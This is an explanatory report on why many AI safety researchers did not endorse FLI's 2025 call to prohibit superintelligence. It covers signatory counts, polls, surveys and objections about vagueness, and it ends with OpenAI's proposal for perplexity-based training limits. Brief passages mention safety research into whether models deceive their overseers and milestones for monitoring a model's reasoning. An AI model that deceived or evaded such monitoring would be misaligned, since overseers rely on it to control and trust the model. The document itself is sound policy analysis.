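# Why some AI safety researchers declined to endorse the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence

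## What did the 2025 statement ask for, and who signed it?

The Statement on Superintelligence is a one-sentence open letter calling for a ban on developing AI far more capable than any human. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of powerful technologies since 2014, released it on 22 October 2025. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, along with a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Prince Harry and tens of thousands of members of the public. Many people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, also signed, but many of their colleagues did not, even though they too think advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Almost none of the safety specialists at the leading AI companies signed.

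### The text

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". It includes no draft law, enforcing body, date, or measure of how broad the consensus or how strong the buy-in would have to be.

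In a short preamble above the sentence, FLI acknowledges that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, but notes that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. It lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to national security threats and even human extinction. Superintelligence is defined only in the preamble, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

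The statement's definition of superintelligence sets a high bar. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected comments from signers. One of them, the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish, explained that the definition covers systems that out-think people at persuasion, hacking, research and politics, not just at maths and coding. FLI defined the term less carefully in its launch press release, which its website now carries under a later date as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. There, superintelligence only has to beat all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which could include many more systems. Critics have stressed how hard the term is to define.

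Signers disagreed on whether to call the proposal a ban. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In the same release, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts "want to ban it", and FLI soon titled a newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* (Future of Life Institute). The text supports either reading. It calls for prohibiting development until two conditions are met, much as drug regulators prohibit a new medicine until trials show that it is safe, and few people would call that a ban on medicines. How far the comparison holds depends on whether anyone could ever meet the two conditions.

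The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which a campaign site hosts as Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions from the 2025 statement among many other demands. It would require scientists to agree that superintelligence "can" be done safely, where the 2025 text uses "will". The older wording is stricter because it requires confidence in the people building the system as well as confidence that a safe method exists. In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to prohibit superintelligence.

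### Common knowledge

According to its preamble, FLI's statement was meant to "create common knowledge" that more and more experts and well-known people oppose racing to build superintelligence. FLI did not present it as draft legislation.

In game theory, a belief is common knowledge in a group when everyone holds it, everyone knows that the others hold it, everyone knows that this is known, and so on without end. If a hundred researchers each think the race to superintelligence is reckless but assume the other ninety-nine disagree, nobody speaks up, and the silence seems to confirm their assumption. Sending each of them the result of a secret ballot would only partly help, because they would learn the true number without knowing whether the others had seen it. A public list of names makes the belief common knowledge, because everyone who reads it knows that everyone else can read it too.

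A vague sentence may serve this purpose better than an exact one, since more people can sign it. Scott Alexander, another widely read blogger on AI risk, defended the statement by arguing that people first show that they care, and specific plans come afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, signed it and called it "basically common sense", adding that it was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the vagueness because he thought any way of carrying out the demand would look far less attractive than the sentence did.

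The statement's defenders treated it as an expression of opinion, but it is worded as a demand for a prohibition. A researcher who disliked the race to build superintelligence but doubted the ban could not sign only the part they agreed with.

### The two statements of 2023

FLI had already proposed a more exact policy, with a threshold and a minimum length. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable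 doubt". FLI added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time Kahn (2023) reported on it in *Fortune*, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also mentioned signatures from engineers at DeepMind, a leading lab. The count eventually reached 31,810. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), which covered the next FLI statement.

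People stayed off the pause letter for opposite reasons. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023). Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, wrote in TIME that he did not sign because the letter asked for too little, though he thought a six-month moratorium was better than none. Readers therefore can't tell from a missing name whether the person found the demand too strong or too weak.

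Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement that didn't call for a pause, law or deadline. Signers of the *Statement on AI Risk* agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as it is for pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers on that scale. The organisers said they wanted common knowledge of how many experts took the worst risks seriously, and FLI described its own aim in nearly the same words in 2025.

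The 2023 extinction statement drew signatures from people who had not signed the pause letter. The first report in The New York Times, *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, said more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed executives from Microsoft and Google, and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

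On thezvi, Mowshowitz placed the 2025 statement between the pause letter, which he had declined to sign, and the extinction statement, which he had signed. He signed the 2025 statement too. He argued that it goes further than naming a priority but would not stop anyone from building ordinary AI now, and that people who think superintelligence is many years away should expect it to delay very little in the meantime. That seems right about the near term, since the pause letter would have applied to the next large training run, whereas a ban on superintelligence applies at a point nobody can date. But the 2025 statement asks for more in terms of duration, because the pause could have ended after six months and the ban has no end date.

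### The signatories

FLI sought a broad range of signatories for the 2025 statement. In its press release, it named five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, the actor Stephen Fry and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. It also named Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. By FLI's next newsletter, the signatories included eight laureates, seven former members of Congress, and AI researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The company executives FLI named were Emad Mostaque, formerly of Stability AI, and Peng Zhang. None of the three chief executives who had led the list in 2023 was among the signatories FLI announced.

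Some early coverage reported just over 800 signatories, while Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, reported more than 1,000 on the morning of release. FLI then opened the list to the public and claimed over 15,000 by that evening. Mowshowitz saw 32,214 when he wrote his post shortly afterwards. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported over 50,000, and FLI's own newsletter reported almost 65,000.

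Later signature counts differ. The counter on the statement's website stood at 71,390 in late July 2026, while FLI's index of its open letters gives 134,015 (Future of Life Institute). The higher figure was already circulating earlier that year, so growth over the summer cannot explain the gap. The lower figure includes 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In the statement's first days, a forum user, plex (2025), guessed in *Statement on Superintelligence* that Ekō checked names less strictly and that FLI was adding those names to the total. The higher figure may include more names from partner campaigns, but this is also a guess.

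Which total is right hardly matters to the question of what AI safety researchers thought. FLI checks every published name by email, spam filter and staff review, and marks some as verified after direct contact or a public declaration, but these checks don't show how many signers know anything about AI.

### The poll

FLI released a poll with the statement to support the claim that the public agreed with it. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online, through text messages and a survey panel, between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The margin of error is ±2.2 percentage points.

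Respondents first read a description of "Superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", such as inventing new technologies, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. They also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build such systems, and that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks. Finally, they read that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. The description was reasonably balanced, though most respondents had probably never considered the question before.

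The headline result, that 64% did not want superhuman AI developed under current conditions, combines two answers. About 30% said it should never be developed, which leaves about 34% who would allow it once developers had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Only the second group's view is close to the statement's position, because a permanent ban goes further than the signatories asked.

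The other headline number is 5%, the share of respondents who said AI should be developed "as quickly as possible". *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) described them in its summary as supporters of the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Bryson Gillette counted 16% as content with development, because it also included people who would leave it to normal business processes, and placed another 16% in an ambiguous middle. In the press release, Tegmark said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He got that figure by subtracting the 5% from 100%, so it includes people who were ambivalent or undecided, as well as people who were happy to leave development to companies.

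Other results are consistent with the 64%. Almost three quarters (73%) supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. These results don't settle much, because respondents could support several approaches at once, and some backed ones that conflict. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group reported, but even more of them supported heavy regulation. Of those who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. But people who described themselves as advanced or expert users leaned towards development.

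The poll is decent evidence that Americans were wary, but weaker evidence that they supported the signatories' proposal of a legal prohibition with these two conditions.

### Why a safety researcher's name counted for more

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their safety staff work to make those models safe or to assess how dangerous they are. Many other safety researchers work at universities and nonprofits.

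Safety researchers' signatures mattered to the campaign partly because the statement's first condition was that a ban last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety. These researchers would largely make up that consensus, so their view of how far off it is counts as evidence in a way that an actor's or an admiral's does not. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter argued that a list headed by leading scientists also made it harder for critics to dismiss talk of superintelligence and its risks as lacking mainstream scientific support, as they had long done. The public seems to trust such researchers too. In FLI's poll, 69% named university or nonprofit AI researchers, or international bodies, among the sources they would most trust on AI safety, while far fewer named companies and their executives.

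Staff at the frontier labs work with models before the public sees them, and they hear how their employers talk about the goal. Kokotajlo, explaining why he signed, recalled hearing at OpenAI that the company had to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) or else people would be angry and not let it be built. An employee who signs also opposes the plans, and perhaps the financial interest, of their employer, which makes the signature harder to dismiss. The 2023 extinction statement had shown how valuable such signatures could be. The New York Times opened its report on that statement by noting that the people giving the warning were building the technology themselves. In 2025 FLI had a far longer and more varied list of signatories, but very few from inside the labs.

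## How many safety researchers declined, and how are their reasons known?

Nobody knows how many AI safety researchers declined to sign the 2025 statement. FLI published the names of people who signed, but the list doesn't show whom the organisers asked, who read the text and refused, or who never saw it. The closest available figure is FLI's November 2025 count of signatures from employees of leading AI companies, which covers all staff, not just those working on safety.

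### Signatures from inside the labs

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) found that six current Anthropic employees had signed, along with five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI. Nobody in the corporate leadership of those three companies had signed, nor had any current employees of Meta, xAI, or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. FLI's newsletter had earlier mentioned Meta researchers among the signers, but they were probably former employees.

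Fifteen signatures is very few for companies this large. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced staff totals that Andrew Trask had taken from LinkedIn in July 2026: 5,567 people at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind. By those totals, about one employee in 1,750 had signed. The companies were probably smaller in November 2025, but even if they had half as many staff, only about one in 900 had signed.

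Most of those employees don't work on safety, and FLI didn't say how many of the fifteen did. Even if all fifteen were safety staff, and the three companies had only 300 safety staff between them, 95% of those staff would not have signed. The 300 is an invented figure, and FLI may have missed people who signed without naming their employer, but these numbers would have to be very wrong for many of the safety staff to have signed.

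The chief executives of the US frontier labs are the only group publicly reported to have been invited to sign and to have declined. FLI's Max Tegmark wrote that he personally offered the statement to all of them and that none signed. He didn't report what reasons they gave, if any.

Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese company z.AI, did sign. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) pointed to his signature in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, which announced its ratings of AI companies' safety practices. In the same announcement, FLI described all the companies it rated, including z.AI, as explicitly racing to build AGI or superintelligence. So the head of an AI company can sign the statement, apparently while the company stays in the race. The statement asks for a prohibition on everyone, and a chief executive can want that without being willing to stop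 alone.

### What a missing name can mean

Tegmark divided the AI safety community into people who want to race to superintelligence "safely" and people who don't want to race at all, and he thought the 2025 statement conveniently separated the two. But sorting people by signature would misplace at least one person he described, an employee of one of the top companies who told him that he would sign if he weren't afraid of how it would affect him professionally.

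Some readers objected to the division. One wanted an ambitious attempt at global coordination, but also safety work that would help if coordination failed, and thought a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop unilaterally. This reader was annoyed that Tegmark didn't seem to understand that position. Another reader defended the division, arguing that people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, have very different aims from people who don't, and that treating them as allies hides this.

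A researcher's name may be missing from the statement for at least five reasons. They may reject what the statement asks for, agree with it but dislike the wording, or agree but fear the consequences of signing. They may also be undecided, or nobody may have asked them to sign.

The evidence is clearest for rejection, because a few people explained their reasons in public. An OpenAI employee wrote that they would not sign because they found the statement vague and likely to lead to bad laws and secret development. They also encouraged colleagues who agreed with it to sign. Such explanations from inside a frontier lab are rare, but this one gives only one person's reasons.

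Disagreement over wording is harder to classify. One commenter, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, would have signed the new one without its demand for strong public support. That could be a complaint about drafting or a rejection of half the proposal. Others may have disliked the campaign more than the statement itself. One signer thought that FLI's announcement email, which talked about taking "our future back from Big Tech", might put off undecided people who work at large technology companies.

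So far, there is only thin evidence that some researchers declined because they feared the consequences. Tegmark's account of an anonymous employee is second-hand, and Tegmark was himself asking for signatures. The OpenAI employee did not believe that colleagues would suffer professionally for signing. Neither account does much to show how common the fear was.

People who were undecided or were never asked leave almost no trace. The organisers circulated the text privately before the launch, so a researcher outside their networks could not have been on the first list. After the launch anyone could sign online, although one forum user complained that the website failed to load two days running. Not being asked is therefore a good explanation for missing the launch, but a weaker one for still being absent a month later. It can still explain some of the later absences, since plenty of people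 ignore petitions they broadly agree with.

### The reasons researchers gave for refusing an earlier text

The longest list of reasons comes from a separate campaign. Before FLI released its statement, an organiser who writes under the name Ishual worked with others to privately ask researchers to sign a short call for a ban on superintelligence. They approached people who had worked on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or on other technical ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. Most worked outside the frontier labs. Some said they agreed with the call but declined to sign it. Ishual and a co-author collected their objections and answered each one on LessWrong, an online forum popular with safety researchers.

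They were discussing an earlier text, which is easy to confuse with FLI's 2025 statement, partly because Ishual had also spent months secretly circulating FLI's version. One objection was that the earlier statement included no clear mechanism for lifting the ban, whereas FLI's sets two conditions for doing so. After FLI's launch, Ishual wrote that the new statement seemed to deal with many of the earlier complaints. The list is therefore only indirect evidence of why researchers refused to sign FLI's statement, though it is good evidence of why they refuse to sign statements of this kind.

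The list has fourteen entries. Many are objections to the sentence itself: it used an ambiguous term, left out the person's main concern, or made the point less accurately than they would have. Some researchers doubted that signing was their job, because they didn't consider themselves experts or felt that taking a position on policy required more thought than giving an opinion on facts. People who already spoke publicly about the danger saw little point in also endorsing a one-line summary.

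Other objections were to the ban itself. Some researchers would not support a permanent ban, or thought governments and companies would find superintelligence too tempting to pass up. Others thought the safety community had limited political capital and should save it until after a catastrophe, when politicians would be readier to act. Some did not want to take a public stand.

Ishual and the co-author conceded that people who strongly agreed with the core of the statement but thought it misrepresented their views had a good reason not to sign. They only asked such people to consider whether the difference outweighed the value of making a shared belief common knowledge.

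The authors wanted signatures, though, and they paraphrased the objections without saying how many people had raised each one. They also left out researchers who opposed a ban, because they were writing for people who already agreed with them. So the list can't show which reason was the most common, and it gives little information about the safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It does show that some researchers agree with a ban but won't sign a call for one, so a missing signature is poor evidence of what a researcher believes.

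One reader blamed the organisers for the refusals, arguing that they should not have written the statement before emailing researchers to ask whether they would sign. The reader thought the organisers should first have asked the researchers they most wanted what sort of statement they could sign, and then expected several rounds of revision and compromise. The reader believed that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the 2023 extinction statement this way. Another commenter compared this approach to that of scientific bodies, whose members revise a position statement until nobody has a major objection.

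Ishual called this a great but difficult strategy, and thought FLI had done something similar by securing some of the major signatories before the text went any further. Changing a statement later is hard because every existing signatory has to approve the new version.

The criticism has some force, because people who weren't consulted may refuse to sign more over the drafting than the policy. But consultation also has a drawback, since a sentence that most lab safety staff would have accepted in 2025 might have looked a lot like the 2023 extinction statement, which proposed no specific action.

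FLI let signatories qualify their support in a comment of up to 600 characters beside their name. This helps someone who thinks the statement leaves something out, but not someone who thinks it is wrong. Signatories also had disagreements that a list of names doesn't show. One wrote that they had hesitated for the opposite reason to most critics. The wording seemed to allow superintelligence once there was some scientific consensus and public support, and they thought it would still be too dangerous in many of those cases.

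### Surveys of safety researchers

A confidential survey would avoid some of these problems, because people could answer without publicly supporting a campaign. Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of safety researchers whether they agree with the 2025 statement's demand.

The closest attempt came a year and a half before the statement, when Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024), they report that more than 60% agreed with the sentence "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Compared with the fifteen signatures across three companies, this suggests that far more researchers favour some kind of slowdown than will sign a call for a ban.

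The survey can't show how many of them would support a ban, however, because both someone who wants development to go at half the speed and someone who wants it to stop could agree with the sentence. When a reader raised this, Berg accepted that the question couldn't separate the two views and explained that it was meant to find out whether researchers thought the current pace was acceptable. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer write-up by AE Studio, reports that the best predictor of a researcher's answer was how much they valued individual liberty, which hints that compulsion might matter. AE Studio suggested a follow-up on how researchers would react to a government-enforced pause, which is much closer to what FLI later proposed.

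The sample was also self-selected. AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on two forums and offered to donate $40 to charity for each participant who was currently living on grants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each had at least one respondent, but salaried lab staff had less reason to take part because they didn't qualify for the donation. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more.

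AE Studio found that researchers were often wrong about what their colleagues thought. For example, they expected the field to see safety research and work on more capable AI as incompatible, but most respondents did not. This bears on FLI's argument about common knowledge, because researchers could also misjudge how many of their colleagues would support a ban.

Later surveys covered other topics. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) reported the views of 59 attendees of a private summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The published results don't include a question about a ban or pause, although one respondent commented that a slowdown, pause or moratorium should be its own category and get much more support. Critics complained that the organisers had mostly invited people from one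 part of the field, and one guessed that this part represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Even with a perfect sample, the risk estimates wouldn't show who favours prohibition, because someone can put the chance of disaster at 25% and still believe that a ban would fail or make things worse.

CaML, a group that works on making AI compassionate, collected 1,444 votes across 15 online polls for *What is the alignment community thinking*, which reported nothing about a ban either. The group was mostly interested in topics such as animal suffering, and it called for a more rigorous study of opinion in the field. In an informal poll of users of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people interested in AI risk write, 13% wanted AGI never to be built, 26% wanted a pause now and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold was reached. Only 39 people voted, and they weren't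 necessarily researchers.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey covered AI researchers in general, not safety specialists, and its headline result again combines people who want to slow development with people who want to stop it.

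*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, published in May 2026, proposes surveying the labs' own researchers about a conditional pause, then inviting them to pledge to walk out together if an agreed condition is met. It predicts that the survey would be useful even if the walkout never happened.

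## Was the statement too vague to endorse?

An OpenAI employee who declined to sign the 2025 statement explained on LessWrong that they found it "vague, hard to operationalize". They argued that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that it is even less clear what would count as working on superintelligence rather than on AI in general. They expected laws based on the statement to turn out badly, partly because a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. They still favoured thoughtful regulation of AI.

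A better definition of superintelligence would only partly answer this objection. Even if everyone agreed on the definition, a company would still need to know which of its current projects count as developing superintelligence.

### The definition

The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is precise enough to settle some cases. A system that beats every human at mathematics but is mediocre at persuasion and planning is not superintelligent. A system that significantly outperformed everyone at mathematics, science, law, persuasion and essentially all other cognitive tasks would qualify even if it had no body and could not fold laundry, because the definition does not cover physical tasks.

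Other cases are harder to judge because the preamble doesn't define how large a lead is "significant" or how many exceptions "essentially all" allows. "All humans" could also mean either the best individual or a large organisation working together. Outperforming the best programmer is much easier than outperforming a company that employs ten thousand programmers. The description in FLI's poll gave outmanoeuvring human organisations as an example, but the statement doesn't.

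Legislators, regulators and courts deal with words like "significant" all the time, so these gaps look fixable. The bigger problem is that the definition classifies finished systems, but a company needs to know before training whether it may go ahead.

In the United States, the word "superintelligence" has since become less clear. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Agencies are to use the new term and the abbreviation "SI" in official communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The lawyer Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal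 definitions stay as they are for now.

Trump signed the order on 29 September 2026, so it can't explain why anyone declined to endorse the 2025 statement. But the federal government now uses the word "superintelligence" for systems that include ordinary chatbots, so anyone drafting an American ban on superintelligence has to make clear that the ban doesn't cover everything the government calls by that name.

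### Which training runs would a ban cover?

Suppose a lab is about to train a large general-purpose model. It wants the model to be better at nearly everything, but it won't know how much better until training ends. Suppose also that well-informed forecasters put the chance of the run producing superintelligence at 1%, 10% or 50%. These percentages are only illustrative, and nobody can reliably estimate the real ones.

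Legislators could apply a ban on "the development of superintelligence" to such a run in at least three ways. They could prohibit only systems that turn out to meet the definition, prohibit runs in which the lab aims to build superintelligence, or prohibit runs that risk producing it. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, read the statement in the third way, as barring anyone from doing anything with "a substantial chance of being the proximate cause" of superintelligence.

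| Case | Ban by result | Ban by aim | Ban by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General training run, 1% chance | Legal unless the model turns out to be superintelligent | Illegal if the lab is pursuing superintelligence | Probably legal |
| General training run, 10% chance | As above | As above | Open to dispute |
| General training run, 50% chance | As above | As above | Illegal |
| System that beats all humans at mathematics only | Legal | Legal unless the lab means it as a step towards superintelligence | Legal unless it could go on to build much better AI |
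| Safety tests on an existing model | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Training a stronger model for safety research | Legal unless the model turns out to be superintelligent | Legal if safety is the real aim | Depends on the chance, as for any other run |

A ban that applied only after a lab had built superintelligence would come too late. Banning work that aims at superintelligence would cover nearly everything the leading labs do, because many of them openly say they want to build it, but a lab might avoid such a ban by rewriting its mission statement.

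Mowshowitz's reading is the most sensible of the three, but it needs a numerical threshold. Almost anyone who worries about superintelligence would call a 50% chance substantial. Even a 1% chance per training run adds up, because labs train many models. If each run independently has a 1% chance of producing superintelligence, the chance that at least one of *n* runs does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 50% at 69 runs. At 10% per run, it passes 50% at seven. A regulator who judged each run separately and approved any with a 1% chance could therefore approve them all and end up with superintelligence.

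Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, attacked the 2025 statement as a "Stop AI" letter, although he had also said that he didn't expect even AGI any time soon. Mowshowitz found this odd, writing on thezvi that if Krishnan was right about AGI, a ban on superintelligence alone would stop nothing for years. Krishnan's complaint makes more sense if he assumed that the ban would in practice cover AI development generally, which is close to what the OpenAI employee argued. Two informed people could read the same sentence very differently, which is some evidence that it is vague.

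The words "proximate cause" are also a problem because the most important training run might not be the one that produces superintelligence. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that further training of today's models could produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then most likely build smarter systems itself. The lab that trained the AI researcher would not be the proximate cause of what followed. A law that covered only the last step might apply too late to help, while one that also covered the earlier steps would restrict much of the ordinary work of a frontier lab.

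One signer, commenting on Mowshowitz's post, argued that the statement should have prohibited AGI as well, because nobody can be confident that a given advance will lead to human-level AI and no further. Once a system matches a person, its developers could get something superhuman by adding hardware to make it think faster or by running many copies. The OpenAI employee also doubted that anyone could separate superintelligence from the work that leads up to it, but concluded that there should be no such ban.

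The ban's unclear scope also affects safety research. Any version of the ban would let a team study whether an existing model deceives its overseers. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable models, and a team that trains one to study that behaviour is doing what any other developer does, with the same chance of an unwanted result.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the statement, had a similar worry. He said he did not understand "how existing research could really proceed, in practice" under a ban that lasted until someone had shown superintelligence to be safe. He added that he would have stayed silent if FLI had written that nobody should ever build it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the "until" was meant to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball would not have stayed silent. Ball's preference makes some sense, though,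 because people can treat "never" as a moral position, whereas "not until it is safe" leads them to ask who will do the research to establish that, and on which models.

### Principle first, wording later

Many people had asked FLI president Max Tegmark why the statement didn't define its terms as carefully as a law would. He explained on LessWrong that FLI meant to leave such questions until there was the political will for a ban. He gave the example of laws against child pornography, where experts and legislators settled who counts as a child only after there was broad agreement that some ban was needed. In his exchange with Ball, which Mowshowitz summarised on thezvi, Tegmark made the same point about child labour, arguing that campaigners were right to demand a ban without first defining "child" or "labour".

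Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence. Mowshowitz accepted that such restrictions are easier to implement but doubted that this mattered, because the principle is the same.

It matters more than Mowshowitz allowed. Campaigners against child labour could point to a seven-year-old working in a cotton mill, which is child labour under any definition, so the arguments over wording concerned edge cases such as teenagers and family farms. No superintelligence exists yet, and from outside the company a training run with a 50% chance of producing one might look much like a run with a 1% chance. The uncertainty therefore affects the main case as well as the edges. Tegmark's comparison shows that people can reasonably demand a ban before anyone has drafted it, but not that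 the drafting will go well.

A LessWrong commenter who defended the statement pointed to coordination that didn't depend on legislation: the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, in which biologists held off from some gene-splicing experiments around the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, and the voluntary technical standards that email providers use against abuse. The commenter thought it made sense to build consensus on the goal of avoiding superintelligence first, because far more people share that goal than agree on a strategy. These examples answer people who assume that a ban must mean a treaty or a world regulator. But AI developers who wanted to follow the biologists would first have to work out what to hold off from, whereas the biologists could say which experiments they meant.

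Besides defending statements of intent in general, Scott Alexander challenged Ball's assumptions about how governments would implement the ban and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing, according to Mowshowitz's summary. Ball had argued that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Mowshowitz replied that a policy of building superintelligence shortly after it becomes possible would not feel nice to sign either. This is a fair point against anyone who spells out the drawbacks of a ban but leaves the alternative vague. It is weaker against someone with a different policy in mind, and Ball said he preferred practical, incremental work.

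More precise wording may not have won many more signatures. Sam Altman complained that even the 2023 pause letter, which set a threshold and a minimum length for the pause, lacked technical nuance. A more detailed statement also gives people more to disagree with. FLI could probably have specified which training runs it meant, but some people who signed the vaguer version would then not have signed.

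### The sentence or the laws

People who disagree about whether to sign may have different ideas of what a signature endorses. It can be taken to mean that some version of a ban would be good, or as support for whatever laws are likely to follow. Suppose two researchers agree about AI, and both think that a legislature acting on the statement has a one in five chance of writing a good law and a four in five chance of writing a harmful one. One signs because a good version is possible and the public should know that experts want it. The other declines because the most likely result is a harmful law that their signature would have supported.

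The OpenAI employee took the second view, objecting to what would happen when people tried to turn the statement into laws. Mowshowitz took something like the first. He valued the statement for creating common knowledge and did not think it had to ask for a particular policy in the short term. He reported on thezvi that Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting the race to superintelligence, would have written a different statement but signed this one. Mowshowitz felt the same way, and did not want small differences to divide people who agreed on the main point.

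Both views are reasonable, but the wording makes it harder to treat a signature as only an expression of concern. The signers "call for a prohibition", and a prohibition on companies normally means a law. Asking in 2025 what such a law would look like was realistic, whether or not the statement prompted the British and American bills of September 2026. The 2023 extinction statement named a priority and left the policy open, so it did not raise this question. That may be one reason lab staff found it easier to sign.

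However, a researcher who applied the employee's standard consistently would sign very few open letters, because almost any short demand could lead to a bad law. That includes a demand for more transparency, which the employee considered essential.

### OpenAI's yardstick

The 2025 statement gave no number that developers could use to decide when to stop. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist tried to supply one. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI companies use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

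A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average −ln *p* over the text. A model that gave each of these tokens a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that gave each 60% would score 0.51. Lower scores mean better predictions. Researchers usually measure log-perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. They also call the result pretraining loss.

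Pachocki published scores for 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities to appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7, but didn't know what they would be. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quoted the central proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One milestone might be a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

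Like the 2025 statement, Pachocki's proposal would require developers to meet a condition before passing a certain point, but it uses a measurable quantity instead of the word "superintelligence" and an industry standard instead of a prohibition. If the measure worked, the objection that nobody can put such a demand into practice would be much weaker.

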